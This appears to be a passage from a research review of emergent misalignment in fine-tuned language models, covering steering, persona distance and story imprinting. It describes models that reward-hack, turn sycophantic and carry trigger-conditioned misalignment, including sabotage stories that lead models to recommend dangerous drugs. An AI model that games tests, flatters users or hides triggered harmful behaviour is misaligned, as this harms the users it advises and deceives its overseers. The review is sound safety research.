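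The pattern does not hold for other models or datasets. Qwen2.5-7B and 14B showed little misalignment at any rank. Full fine-tuning made GPT-4o misaligned when the data was insecure code, and Qwen2.5-32B when it was bad medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt propose that some datasets are closer than others to a model's misaligned persona, so that fitting them produces misalignment even without a capacity limit. But they acknowledge that the distance they can measure is nearly the same for medical advice and code.

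*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern for subtle misinformation and risky financial advice. The drifts from full fine-tuning and LoRA had cosines of at least 0.91, with a median of 0.98. The drift's main direction also changed little between ranks 4 and 128, while misalignment increased with rank. The different datasets may explain the conflict with Drake and Eberstadt. If the direction stays almost the same while misalignment rises, the cosine can't predict the rise. The drift's length, or a small part of the drift that barely affects the cosine, would have to account for it.

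### Steering away during training

Steering a model away from a misalignment direction during fine-tuning can increase emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt did this with Qwen2.5-7B while fully fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from an average of 24.2% to 49.7% over three training runs. When they used random directions of the same length as a control, the rate was between 15.5% and 19.4%.

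This is the reverse of the preventative steering that Chen and colleagues used, and the same reasoning explains it. If fitting the training data requires the activations to lie a distance t along the direction, and the researchers add s during training, the weights have to learn a shift of t − s. In preventative steering s is positive, so the weights learn a smaller shift. Here s is negative, so they learn a shift larger than t, and the finished model goes further along the direction than it would have without steering. As expected, the effect grew with the strength of the steering. In one run, misaligned answers rose from 24.0% to 37.8% at strength 2 and 51.2% at strength 4.

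Drake and Eberstadt also steered a model towards the misalignment direction while it trained on insecure code, and this produced no more misalignment than steering towards a random direction. They take this as evidence that movement along one direction during training is not enough to create broad misalignment. A simpler explanation is that steering towards a direction during training reduces how much the weights need to change along it.

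Removing the direction completely had a different effect from steering away from it. When Drake and Eberstadt projected it out of the activations during LoRA training on insecure code, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% for a random direction. They attribute the contrast with medical advice to the data, arguing that the persona is a shortcut for insecure code but part of how the model solves the task for medical advice. But the two experiments also differ in model size, training method and type of intervention. The weights can compensate for a constant push along the direction, but not for a projection that resets the activations' component along it to zero at every step.

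*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also warns against generalising from the increase, noting that the finding applies to a 7B model, medical advice, full fine-tuning and steering during training. It lists a single training run per condition as another limit, but Drake and Eberstadt report three runs.

### How large a cosine has to be

A cosine of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, which sounds like almost no relationship. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it is far more than chance would produce. To see why, rotate the space so that the misalignment direction lies along the first axis. The cosine of a random unit vector u with that direction is then just its first coordinate, u₁. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so the average of u₁² is 1/d. The typical size of a chance cosine is therefore

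1/√d

The activations of Qwen2.5-32B have 5,120 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.014 and falls within 0.027 of zero 95% of the time. The cosine of +0.17 is about 12 standard deviations from zero, −0.10 is about 7, and even the +0.05 at rank 64 is more than 3.

This calculation assumes that all directions are equally likely, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component, two unrelated vectors that vary in the same way have a typical cosine of about 1/√k, where

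k = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

is the effective number of dimensions. It equals d when all the variances are the same and is smaller otherwise. With k = 100, the typical chance cosine would be 0.1, and a value of 0.17 would be unremarkable. The drop from 0.57 to 0.04 after whitening shows how much this can matter.

A better comparison is with models that Drake and Eberstadt trained on secure answers to the same programming requests, which should not cause misalignment. With LoRA, the secure-code drift had a cosine of about 0 with the misalignment direction, so the positive cosine for insecure code seems specific to the harmful data. With full fine-tuning, the average cosine over four runs was −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code. The negative value is well outside the range of chance, but it barely depends on whether the code was insecure.

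A cosine can be statistically clear even when the direction accounts for little of the drift. The squared cosine gives the share of the drift's squared length that lies along the direction, which is 3% for a cosine of 0.17. That small share could still matter for behaviour, because most of the other 97% may have little effect on whether answers are harmful. Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out. Drake and Eberstadt found a modest causal effect when they added a misalignment direction to a different model with the same pre-training. 2.8% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

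### The shift common to harmful and harmless training

Most of the drift in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment was the same for secure and insecure code. They computed an "alignment axis", the difference in activations between the chat model and its base model, and compared it with the drift of four chat models trained on secure or insecure code, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The cosines were all between −0.75 and −0.80. All four models had moved a long way back towards the base model, but only LoRA on insecure code produced substantial misalignment. The training used plain text without the usual chat markers, which may itself have made the models more like the base model.

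This common movement accounts for 56% to 64% of the squared length of each drift. At rank 32, the part along the misalignment direction accounts for about 1%. If two drifts each have a cosine of −0.78 with the alignment axis and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.78², or 0.61. Someone who compared only harmful fine-tunes could mistake this similarity for evidence of a shared misaligned persona.

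This mistake is less likely when researchers compute the direction from misaligned and aligned responses of the same model. The mean activations for both sets of responses contain the common shift, so subtracting one from the other should largely remove it, just as it removes the shared offset from a trait vector. The risk is greatest when researchers compare a model before and after training without also including a harmless fine-tune.

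Role vectors have the same problem. In open models with emergent misalignment, a single shift accounts for most of the movement of the role vectors, and a similar shift appears after narrow fine-tuning that leaves the model aligned. If fine-tuning moves every character by the same amount s, then

r′(p) = r(p) + s

for every persona p. The mean over all personas also moves by s, so subtracting it gives exactly the same centred vectors as before. Centred cosines cannot detect such a shift, and the distances between personas cannot predict how much of it each one receives, because all of them receive the same amount.

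Similarity between personas could only help predict the changes that remain after accounting for the shift they share. The default persona seems to move further from the Assistant end than other characters do, and this gap seems larger in more misaligned models. The evidence comes from only a few models in each family, but it suggests that a persona's movement relative to the others is more informative than its total movement.

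## Distance from the default persona and how far a trained behaviour spreads

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins spread well beyond the persona in which its developer had rewarded it. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for a cause. Creature words were especially common in responses to users who had chosen the Nerdy personality, whose system prompt made the model a playful, nerdy mentor. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

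OpenAI had trained the model to suit the Nerdy personality with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the Nerdy reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of these words rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

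The habit therefore spread, though it remained far more common under the Nerdy prompt. The shares OpenAI reported imply that the model mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response under that prompt as elsewhere. If the rates had been, say, 7.8 and 0.1 mentions per 100 responses and both had doubled, the habit would have carried over completely in relative terms, but the Nerdy persona would have gained 7.8 mentions per 100 and the others only 0.1.

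Part of the spread probably came from reused data. Developers often use a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. A comparison of persona vectors could not have forecast this part of the spread, because it depended on which outputs OpenAI reused. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes OpenAI's stopgap, an instruction telling its coding tool Codex not to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

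### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Zhao and colleagues use the goblins as one of their test cases for the Persona Hierarchy Model. They suggest that the default persona influences a model's behaviour in every context, even when the context calls for another character. If developers train a behaviour under a prompt that elicits something close to the default persona, training changes this shared component and the behaviour appears in many contexts. If the prompt elicits a very different character, training mostly changes a component specific to that character, and the behaviour stays with that character.

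The idea came from a small experiment in which Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests. The fine-tuned model accepted all of them. When a system prompt told it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none under the same prompt. A prompt that told the original model to accept everything raised its acceptance rate only to 76.1%. Behaviour trained without a system prompt can evidently persist under one that forbids it. Testing whether the default persona is special in this respect requires training the same behaviour under many different prompts.

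### Measuring distance and narrowness

Zhao and colleagues did this with 15 system prompts, four behaviours and two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned a separate model for each combination, which makes 120 models with no repeat runs. The prompts include "You are a helpful assistant", a playful mentor based on OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, a string of random tokens, and characters such as an angel, a merchant and a homunculus. Three others are instructions related to the trained behaviours, such as "Keep your reasoning short and concise." (An appendix lists 16 prompts, one more than the number of training contexts.)

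| Behaviour | Training examples | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Goblin mentions | Answers to varied requests, all mentioning a goblin | How often answers to new requests mention one |
| Concise reasoning | 4,802 short, correct solutions to mathematics problems | Length of solutions to 200 other problems |
| Sycophancy | 1,000 exchanges in which the model praises a user's correct arithmetic | How often the model confirms a wrong answer |
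| Reward hacking | Answers that satisfy the stated test without doing the task | How often a program passes the visible test but fails hidden ones |

Before fine-tuning, they computed a context vector μ_ℓ(s) for each prompt s at each layer ℓ, using the 10,000 web texts described earlier. The distance from the default context s₀, which has no added system message, is the average cosine distance over a set L of nine middle layers:

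d(s) = (1/|L|) Σ [1 − cos(μ_ℓ(s), μ_ℓ(s₀))]

The layers are 11 to 19 in Qwen3-4B and 6 to 14 in Llama-3.1-8B.

After fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues measured each model's narrowness, which is the behaviour's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts, excluding any that explicitly request the behaviour. When they trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and in an average of 39.4% with other prompts, so its narrowness was 16.6 percentage points. Concise reasoning has no such rate, so they used the percentage by which solutions were shorter under the training prompt than under the others.

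Narrowness is a difference between rates, so a habit that spreads can still look confined if it starts out rare elsewhere. In the hypothetical ChatGPT rates above, narrowness would double from 7.7 to 15.4 even though mentions doubled everywhere. Narrowness can also be near zero because a model never learned the behaviour, so interpreting it also requires the rate under the training prompt.

In the experiment closest to OpenAI's case, training under the playful mentor prompt gave a narrowness of 61.9 for goblins, so they stayed largely confined to the persona in which the model had learned them. This need not contradict OpenAI's account, because Zhao and colleagues trained on finished examples instead of rewards, did not feed outputs back into later training, and measured differences in rates instead of relative growth.

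### How well distance predicts narrowness

Trained behaviours spread less when the training prompt was further from the default persona. For Qwen3-4B, the Pearson correlation between distance and narrowness averaged 0.72 over the four behaviours, and the Spearman correlation averaged 0.60. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 0.59 and 0.47. The Persona Hierarchy Model also predicts that narrowness rises with distance, but the paper's abstract mistakenly says that it rises with similarity to the default persona.

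Each correlation rests on 15 points. By the usual approximation, a single Pearson correlation of 0.72 from 15 points has a 95% confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.90, and one of 0.59 has an interval of 0.11 to 0.85. Averaging over four behaviours reduces this uncertainty, but by less than it would if the four datasets were independent, as Zhao and colleagues treat them. For a given model, the same 15 distances enter all four correlations, so a prompt that confines behaviour for a reason unrelated to its distance could affect all four. They report permutation tests with p below 0.0001 for both models, but a test that shuffled each dataset separately would not account for this dependence.

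In both models the Pearson correlation is higher than the Spearman correlation by at least 0.12. This may mean that a few very distant prompts with very narrow behaviour account for part of the correlation, and that distance is less informative about prompts at intermediate distances. Zhao and colleagues plot each behaviour separately but report only average correlations. They acknowledge that the correlation's strength varies between datasets, and they present distance as a way to predict which training contexts will produce narrower behaviour than others, not how far a particular behaviour will spread.

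This qualification matters because a prompt has the same distance from the default whichever behaviour is trained, so a developer who knew only that distance could not predict how narrowness would differ between behaviours. In their figures for Qwen3-4B, the helpful-assistant prompt gave a narrowness of 16.6 for goblins and −0.5 for reward hacking, meaning that reward hacking was slightly more common under other prompts than under the training prompt. The playful mentor prompt gave 61.9 for goblins, 26.0 for sycophancy and 18.5 for reward hacking.

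Some prompts may also confine a behaviour because they describe it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under several prompts and then tested it without them. A prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error prevented most of the broad misalignment, but a similarly worded placebo prompt that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that describing the behaviour makes the training examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general.

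Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the prompts which elicited a behaviour most strongly before training were generally the best at containing it. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five tests. In the fifth, none of the prompts elicited the behaviour before training, so the method could not rank them. These figures are not directly comparable with Zhao and colleagues' figures, because Zhao and colleagues measured narrowness, while Wichers and colleagues measured how much training with a prompt reduces a behaviour when the prompt is absent.

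This matters for the Persona Hierarchy Model because one of its training prompts asks for solutions specific to the given test and another asks for short reasoning. If such a prompt is also far from the default, it will strengthen the correlation even though it limits the behaviour's spread by describing the behaviour. Each correlation has 15 points, so one or two such prompts could noticeably change it.

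The wording of the prompts is another simple possible explanation. "You are a helpful assistant" adds little to an empty prompt, whereas one of the characters is an echo formed from "the collective resonances and fading impressions of extinct societies". An unusual prompt could both move the activations further and give the model a clearer cue to associate with the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues do not compare distance with a measure of text similarity, so it is unclear how much the activations improve on predictions made from the wording alone.

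Unusual wording alone does not seem to be enough, however. In a separate experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on risky financial advice with one of four triggers as the system prompt, then asked it general questions from outside finance:

| Trigger | Misaligned answers with trigger | Under other prompts | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 11.4 |
| Date | 60.8% | 40.3% | 20.5 |
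| Six-digit number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 8.2 |
| Homunculus character | 67.0% | 27.7% | 39.3 |

Misalignment spread much further from the random code than from the homunculus, even though the random code is at least as odd a piece of text. This favours an explanation in terms of characters, but the evidence comes from one character, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how far the triggers are from the default persona.

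### Where the trained behaviour depends on the prompt

If a shared persona carries a behaviour across contexts, the relevant changes should appear in a part of the input that every context contains. A chat model's input consists of the system prompt, then the user's message, then a short header that marks the start of the model's turn. This header is the same for every system prompt.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the changes with activation patching. They ran a fine-tuned model under its training prompt and replaced some of its activations at one layer with those of the model before fine-tuning. They did this either at the tokens before the user's message, which include the system prompt, or at the header tokens. If the trained behaviour becomes rarer, the replaced activations helped produce it.

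In the goblin models with narrow behaviour, patching the system prompt greatly reduced goblin mentions, while patching the header had little effect. The reverse was true in the model trained under the helpful-assistant prompt, whose behaviour was broad. For reward hacking, the header mattered more in most models. Patching it at layer 16 in the helpful-assistant model lowered reward hacking from 72% to 46%. But the system prompt again mattered more in models with narrower behaviour.

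These results fit the Persona Hierarchy Model, but most other explanations would predict similar results. A behaviour that appears under every prompt must depend on something the prompts share. Patching shows that the shared change is at the header, but not that it is a persona. A rule such as "mention a goblin in every answer", stored at the same tokens and not tied to any character, would give the same result.

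### Training a model twice

Zhao and colleagues also tried to change the distance, because a correlation across prompts cannot show that distance affects spread. In one set of experiments, they trained each model in two stages. Stage 1 taught a behaviour without a system prompt, and stage 2 taught a behaviour under one of three other prompts. The table gives the results when both stages taught the same behaviour. The first rate in each pair is for the stage 2 training prompt, and the second is the average for other prompts.

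| Training | Goblin mentions | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 only | 40.2% / 46.4% | 60.5% / 52.3% | 74.2% / 64.5% |
| Stage 2 only | 63.8% / 0.4% | 67.1% / 46.1% | 78.0% / 27.0% |
| Both stages | 72.8% / 68.0% | 77.5% / 70.8% | 76.8% / 71.0% |

Stage 1 reduced the narrowness of the goblin habit from 63.5 to 4.8. Much of this reduction is unsurprising, since stage 1 had already spread the habit to other prompts. But the stage 2 training itself also spread much further in a model that already had the habit. After stage 1, it raised goblin mentions by 32.6 points under its own prompt and by 21.6 points under the others. Without stage 1, the same training left mentions under the other prompts at 0.4%.

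One possible reason is that the persona was closer. Another is that stage 2 strengthened an existing general goblin habit, which would take less change than learning a separate habit for one prompt. Cases where the two stages taught different behaviours avoid this ambiguity. Stage 1 reduced narrowness in all of them, by varying amounts. For example, training on goblins first reduced the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4.

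Training on goblins without a system prompt also moved the context vectors of the stage 2 prompts closer to the default. But closeness here means raw cosine distance, which can fall even if the differences between contexts stay the same. In the earlier example with three numbers, doubling the shared offset from 10 to 20 would cut the distance between A and C from 0.025 to 0.006. Under the one-layer argument, a larger shared part would increase carry-over, so the raw distance might still be a useful predictor. But describing the change as one character becoming more like another would be misleading.

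### Aligning one context with another

Zhao and colleagues then changed the distance deliberately. Without a system prompt, they collected the model's responses to 8,000 web texts, and they fine-tuned it to give the same responses under another prompt, such as the playful mentor. Next, they trained a behaviour under that prompt as before. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour they tested. For reward hacking under a prompt to play a competitive character, it fell from 34.6 to 2.0.

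For comparison, they aligned the playful mentor with other characters instead of the default. As a control, they aligned two characters unrelated to the later training prompt by teaching the echo to respond like an amnesiac. In every row below, the distance is between the playful mentor and the default, and the last three columns give the narrowness after training under the playful mentor prompt.

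| Alignment | Distance | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Echo → amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |
| Playful mentor → competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Playful mentor → angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful mentor → amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful mentor → default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |

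Aligning the playful mentor with the default removed 94% of the distance and all of the narrowness of reward hacking. Across the six rows, the Spearman correlation between distance and narrowness is 0.77 for goblins, 0.83 for sycophancy and 0.89 for reward hacking. These correlations come largely from the difference between the default target and the two rows in which the distance hardly changed, so they are weaker evidence than they appear.

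Among the three intermediate targets, greater distance from the default did not consistently go with greater narrowness. The competitor left the playful mentor furthest from the default but gave the lowest narrowness of the three for goblins. The amnesiac brought the playful mentor closest to the default but gave the highest narrowness for sycophancy. These differences are only a few points and may be noise.

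The control gives a rough idea of how large the noise is. Teaching the echo to respond like the amnesiac left the playful mentor's distance almost unchanged, at 0.0211, but the narrowness of sycophancy fell by 9.1 points, which is 45% of the fall that followed alignment with the default. The narrowness of reward hacking rose by 7.5 points. So either additional fine-tuning changes later spread in ways that distance does not capture, or results vary a good deal between runs. Aligning the playful mentor with the default had an effect on reward hacking that is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the effects for the intermediate targets are small enough to dismiss.

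The goblins are an even clearer exception. After alignment with the default, the two context vectors had a cosine of 0.9986, but the narrowness of the goblin habit was still 51.3 points. A context can be almost indistinguishable from the default by this measure and still confine a behaviour. One reason may be that Zhao and colleagues used web texts both to align the contexts and to measure the distance. The playful mentor may have remained more distinct when answering users' requests, which is where the model learned to mention goblins.

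Alignment also changes more than the distance. A model that learns to respond to the playful mentor prompt as though it were absent has partly learned to ignore it, so whatever the model then learns under that prompt will probably also appear without it. This explanation is compatible with the Persona Hierarchy Model, but it doesn't require one persona to underlie all the others. The experiments support the claim that how differently a model treats two prompts affects how far a trained behaviour spreads between them. The distance between the prompts' context vectors is an imperfect measure of that difference in treatment.

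### Holding the default persona in place

If behaviour spreads by changing the default persona, keeping that persona fixed should confine it. Persona-preserving regularisation adds a penalty for changes to the model's responses under the default prompt s₀, while training on the task continues under another prompt:

loss = task loss + average over x of KL( f₀(· | s₀, x) ‖ f(· | s₀, x) )

Here f₀ is the original model, f is the model in training, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the second distribution over responses departs from the first. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with this penalty under the helpful-assistant prompt. Under other prompts, goblin mentions fell from 39.4% to 4.5% and reward hacking fell from 69.5% to 10.7%. Both became slightly more common under the training prompt. They also trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on programming problems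 where it could cheat by supplying its own test function. A version of the penalty reduced cheating from 41.8–54.7% to at most 0.2% under all four prompts tested. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2% with this penalty, 45.4% without it and 38.0% before training. A standard KL penalty under the training prompt also prevented cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%.

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) had already tested a similar penalty, based on KL divergence from a safe reference model, though they got the best overall results by mixing in carefully selected ordinary examples. The new evidence for the Persona Hierarchy Model is that a penalty applied under one prompt protected the model's behaviour under many others, including prompts for characters such as a noir detective. But Zhao and colleagues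 always used the default prompt as the reference, so they did not test whether preserving the model's responses as an angel or a merchant would protect the other contexts equally well. If it did, the default persona would have no special role.

In reinforcement learning, cheating disappeared even under the training prompt, so this result is also not simply a case of the behaviour being confined to that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happens because reinforcement learning can only reward a trick once the model has tried it. Here the penalty made the model less likely to discover the trick, whereas supervised examples demonstrate the behaviour directly.

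### Distance from the training prompt

Distance from the default persona predicts how far a trained behaviour spreads to other prompts on average, but not which prompts it spreads to. According to the Persona Hierarchy Model, a behaviour trained into a character far from the default will spread little on average, but it may still appear readily in a similar character.

Zhao and colleagues collected the data needed to test this. Testing each of a behaviour's 15 models under the 14 prompts it did not train on gives 210 ordered pairs of prompts, each with a cosine and a rate. One could subtract the model's average and the test prompt's average from each rate, then check whether the remainder is higher for more similar prompts. The paper shows part of this grid for goblins in Llama-3.1-8B, where spread varies widely with the training prompt, but it does not relate the individual rates to the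 distances between prompts. The same data could show whether centred cosines predict spread better than raw ones, and whether behaviour spreads equally in both directions between two prompts, as the cosine's symmetry would imply.

Behavioural evidence suggests that a trained behaviour appears more often when the prompt resembles the training context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. When they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. They also trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Under a system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string, 22.3% of its answers to general questions were misaligned,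 compared with less than 0.4% without that prompt.

These models behaved almost as before under the default prompt, so testing only the default persona would have missed the problem. But the cause differs from that in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. In the recipes and the mixed code data, the models learned from harmless examples when not to misbehave, while Zhao and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning had no such contrast between harmful and harmless examples.

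A trained behaviour can spread to prompts worded like the training prompt, even when they mean the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked each trained model its name, in the format used for the 90 answers. Most of the models almost never answered "Hitler" without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training prompt. Some also gave this answer at substantial rates when told to be funny while roleplaying, or never to adopt an unexpected character. Results varied greatly between training runs, from 0% to 90% for the instruction to be funny.

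When the training prompt was instead about how a well-known person from the twentieth century might answer, the Hitler persona returned only under very similar prompts. In another experiment, misalignment spread between prompts that did not resemble each other. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code while told to be "a malicious, evil assistant" also gave misaligned answers when told to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI", although neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so. Dubiński and colleagues did not measure activations, so it is unknown whether the context vectors for these two prompts are closer than their meanings suggest.

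## Stories about characters who resemble the Assistant

If trained behaviour spreads mainly to similar personas, a model that learns about two characters with different habits should adopt the habit of the one it resembles more. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests this with short stories about people. In one set, a helpful character starts talking about bees after someone tells them not to do something, and in the other, a dismissive character starts talking about crows. The researchers fine-tuned a model on both sets and checked which animal the Assistant brought up in ordinary conversations. They call it "story imprinting" when a model adopts a character's behaviour.

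### From a character to the Assistant

For each story, a language model wrote a dialogue between two people and then added narration. Each training example paired a user's request for a story with the story as the Assistant's reply. The request never mentioned the habit, and no example showed the Assistant itself behaving that way. To test the result, the researchers had another language model play a user who asked for everyday advice over several turns.

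A fictional character's behaviour can carry over to an AI system that gives advice. In the first experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, in only 100 of which a helpful character began giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate following an insult was 0.9%. In Kimi-K2.6, an open model, the rate was 5.0% with no stories containing the harmful advice, 18.6% with 100 and 59.9% with 2,000.

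Some of this advice could come from the model giving in to an annoyed user. In a stricter test, the insult had nothing to do with the earlier advice, and the user then asked neutrally which of two options to choose. For example, a user who had mentioned a severe reaction to a drug related to ibuprofen later asked whether to take ibuprofen or acetaminophen. GPT-4.1 trained on 2,000 sabotage stories recommended the dangerous option 8.4% to 64.4% of the time, depending on the scenario, but with 100 stories it almost never did. Kimi-K2.6 trained on 100 stories recommended it 3.2% to 21.5% of the time, although in the ibuprofen scenario it did so 12.6% of the time with no sabotage stories. The evidence for story imprinting is therefore strong with 2,000 stories and weaker with 100.

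Preferences also carried over, even though no character stated them. In another set of stories, a character gives good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration suggests dislike, for instance by describing their fingers pausing over the keys. When asked to choose between helping with a spreadsheet and giving emotional support, Kimi-K2.6 chose the spreadsheet with a probability of 16% after fine-tuning on these stories, 66% after stories whose narration suggested enthusiasm, and 43% after neutral stories. The figure was 36% before any fine-tuning. The stories also increased or decreased the model's preference for logic puzzles, which they did not cover.

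### Rival characters

To find out which characters have the most influence, the researchers paired a helpful, polite character with one of five others. Three of these differed in disposition. One was dismissive, one was sarcastic but useful, and one was a saboteur who sounded expert while giving dangerous advice. The other two were polite but had a different role. One was a peer who worked through the problem alongside the other person, and the other was the one asking for help.

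Each dataset had 4,000 stories about the helpful character and 4,000 about a rival. In half of each character's stories, someone forbade something specific and the character began to mention bees or crows. The other half had neither the prohibition nor the animals. Because one animal might be easier to learn than the other, the researchers also trained models with the animals swapped and averaged the results.

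In Kimi-K2.6, the helpful character had more influence than every rival, which the researchers call the affinity effect. The gap was widest with the dismissive character, whose animal appeared in about 10% of conversations, compared with about 50% for the helpful character's. It was narrowest with the character who asked for help, at about 20% compared with 30%. The effect also appeared when the trigger was rudeness and the habits were talking like a pirate or in Shakespearean English. GPT-4.1 showed the effect with the three rivals the researchers tried, all of which differed in disposition, though its overall rates were lower.

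The Assistant still favoured the helpful character's animal when the prohibition came in the user's first message. The conversation did not yet contain any helpful replies for the model to match, so the preference must depend on something already in the model.

The argument from a single linear layer helps to show what the paired design measures. Let h and d be the activations just after the prohibition in a helpful and a dismissive character's story, and let x be the activation at the same point in a conversation with the Assistant. A training step on the first story raises the score for bees at x in proportion to h · x. A step on the second raises the score for crows in proportion to d · x. If the steps are otherwise equal, the advantage of bees over crows is proportional to

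(h − d) · x

and whatever h and d have in common cancels. Suppose h = (10, 1, 0), d = (10, 0, 1) and x = (10, 0.8, 0.2). The two inner products are 100.8 and 100.2, so either habit would carry over about equally well on its own. The difference of 0.6 decides which one has the advantage.

Training on both sets can make this small difference matter much more, because the model must keep the two characters apart to fit the data. The rates of 50% and 10% therefore show which of two competing habits the Assistant adopts. A model trained only on the dismissive character might mention crows far more than 10% of the time. If so, centred vectors should be better at predicting which habit the Assistant adopts, while raw vectors may be more useful for predicting how often either habit appears.

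### Prompting a different persona

The fine-tuned models had learned the dismissive character's habit, although they rarely showed it in the default persona. When the researchers gave the same models a system prompt for a dismissive persona, the models mentioned the dismissive character's animal more than the helpful character's, reversing their default preference.

The dismissive prompt repeats much of the description that the researchers used to generate the dismissive character, so the reversal could mean only that a near copy of a character brings back that character's habit. But the prompt also reversed the preference of models fine-tuned on helpful and sarcastic characters, with no dismissive character in the data. A persona can therefore apparently adopt a habit from a character it only resembles.

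A prompt for sarcasm also produced a clear reversal in the models trained on the sarcastic character. The prompts for a saboteur and a peer had weaker effects and mostly suppressed the helpful character's habit. Evidently, a persona that moves away from one character does not necessarily adopt the rival's behaviour.

The affinity effect does not require post-training. The researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, directly on the stories, then gave it example dialogues featuring either a helpful AI assistant or Fred, an annoyed friend who would rather be watching television. The helpful assistant favoured the helpful character's animal in all five pairings. Fred favoured the dismissive and sarcastic characters' animals over the helpful character's, but he favoured the helpful character's animal when the other character was the peer or the one asking for help. This makes sense if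 role matters as well as manner, since Fred still answers the questions.

These results come from training on little besides the stories. Simple habits persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat data, but transfer in the base model became much weaker when they mixed in text similar to pre-training data.

### Adding one feature at a time

A reversal shows only that two very different personas behave differently. To see whether transfer changes gradually, the researchers made a rival character who gives useful advice but is sarcastic, puts a numbered list in every reply and ends every reply with a sentence in French. They trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories about this character and the ordinary helpful one, then tested it with prompts that added the three features one at a time. One sequence added sarcasm, then lists, then French, and the other used the reverse order.

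Without a system prompt, the model mostly mentioned the ordinary helpful character's animal. With two of the three features, in either order, the rival's animal was more common. With all three, the helpful character's animal almost disappeared. This is better evidence than the reversal that similarity affects transfer, because the researchers decided how similar each persona was before measuring the result.

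The researchers say only that the trend was mostly increasing. The design gives one reason to expect an exception at the first step. The default persona can use numbered lists, as chat models often do, but the first prompt in each sequence forbids them. That prompt therefore adds one of the rival's features and may remove another. Counting features also assumes that each contributes equally to similarity, which the experiment does not establish.

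The features may act as cues as well as making the persona more similar. If French sentences appear only in the rival's stories, the model could associate French with crows without representing a character. To argue against surface matching, the researchers cite the sabotage and spreadsheet experiments, in which the model generalised from situations and body language to quite different behaviour. Those experiments show that abstract traits can carry over from stories, but they do not rule out simpler associations here.

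The researchers' explanation is that the model matches internal states. Just after the trigger, the story puts the model in a particular state, and the model learns to produce the habit from that state. In a conversation, the model then produces the habit to the extent that its state is similar. This explanation also covers arbitrary quirks in stories about other people. Those quirks fit less easily with the persona selection model because they give no direct evidence about the Assistant's character.

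The state the researchers describe is close to a context vector, since both concern the model before it responds. They did not compare activations or specify how to calculate the similarity. They found that personas judged similar by their descriptions tend to share habits, but did not show that the cosine similarity between two persona vectors predicts which habits the personas share.

### When transfer becomes the measure of similarity

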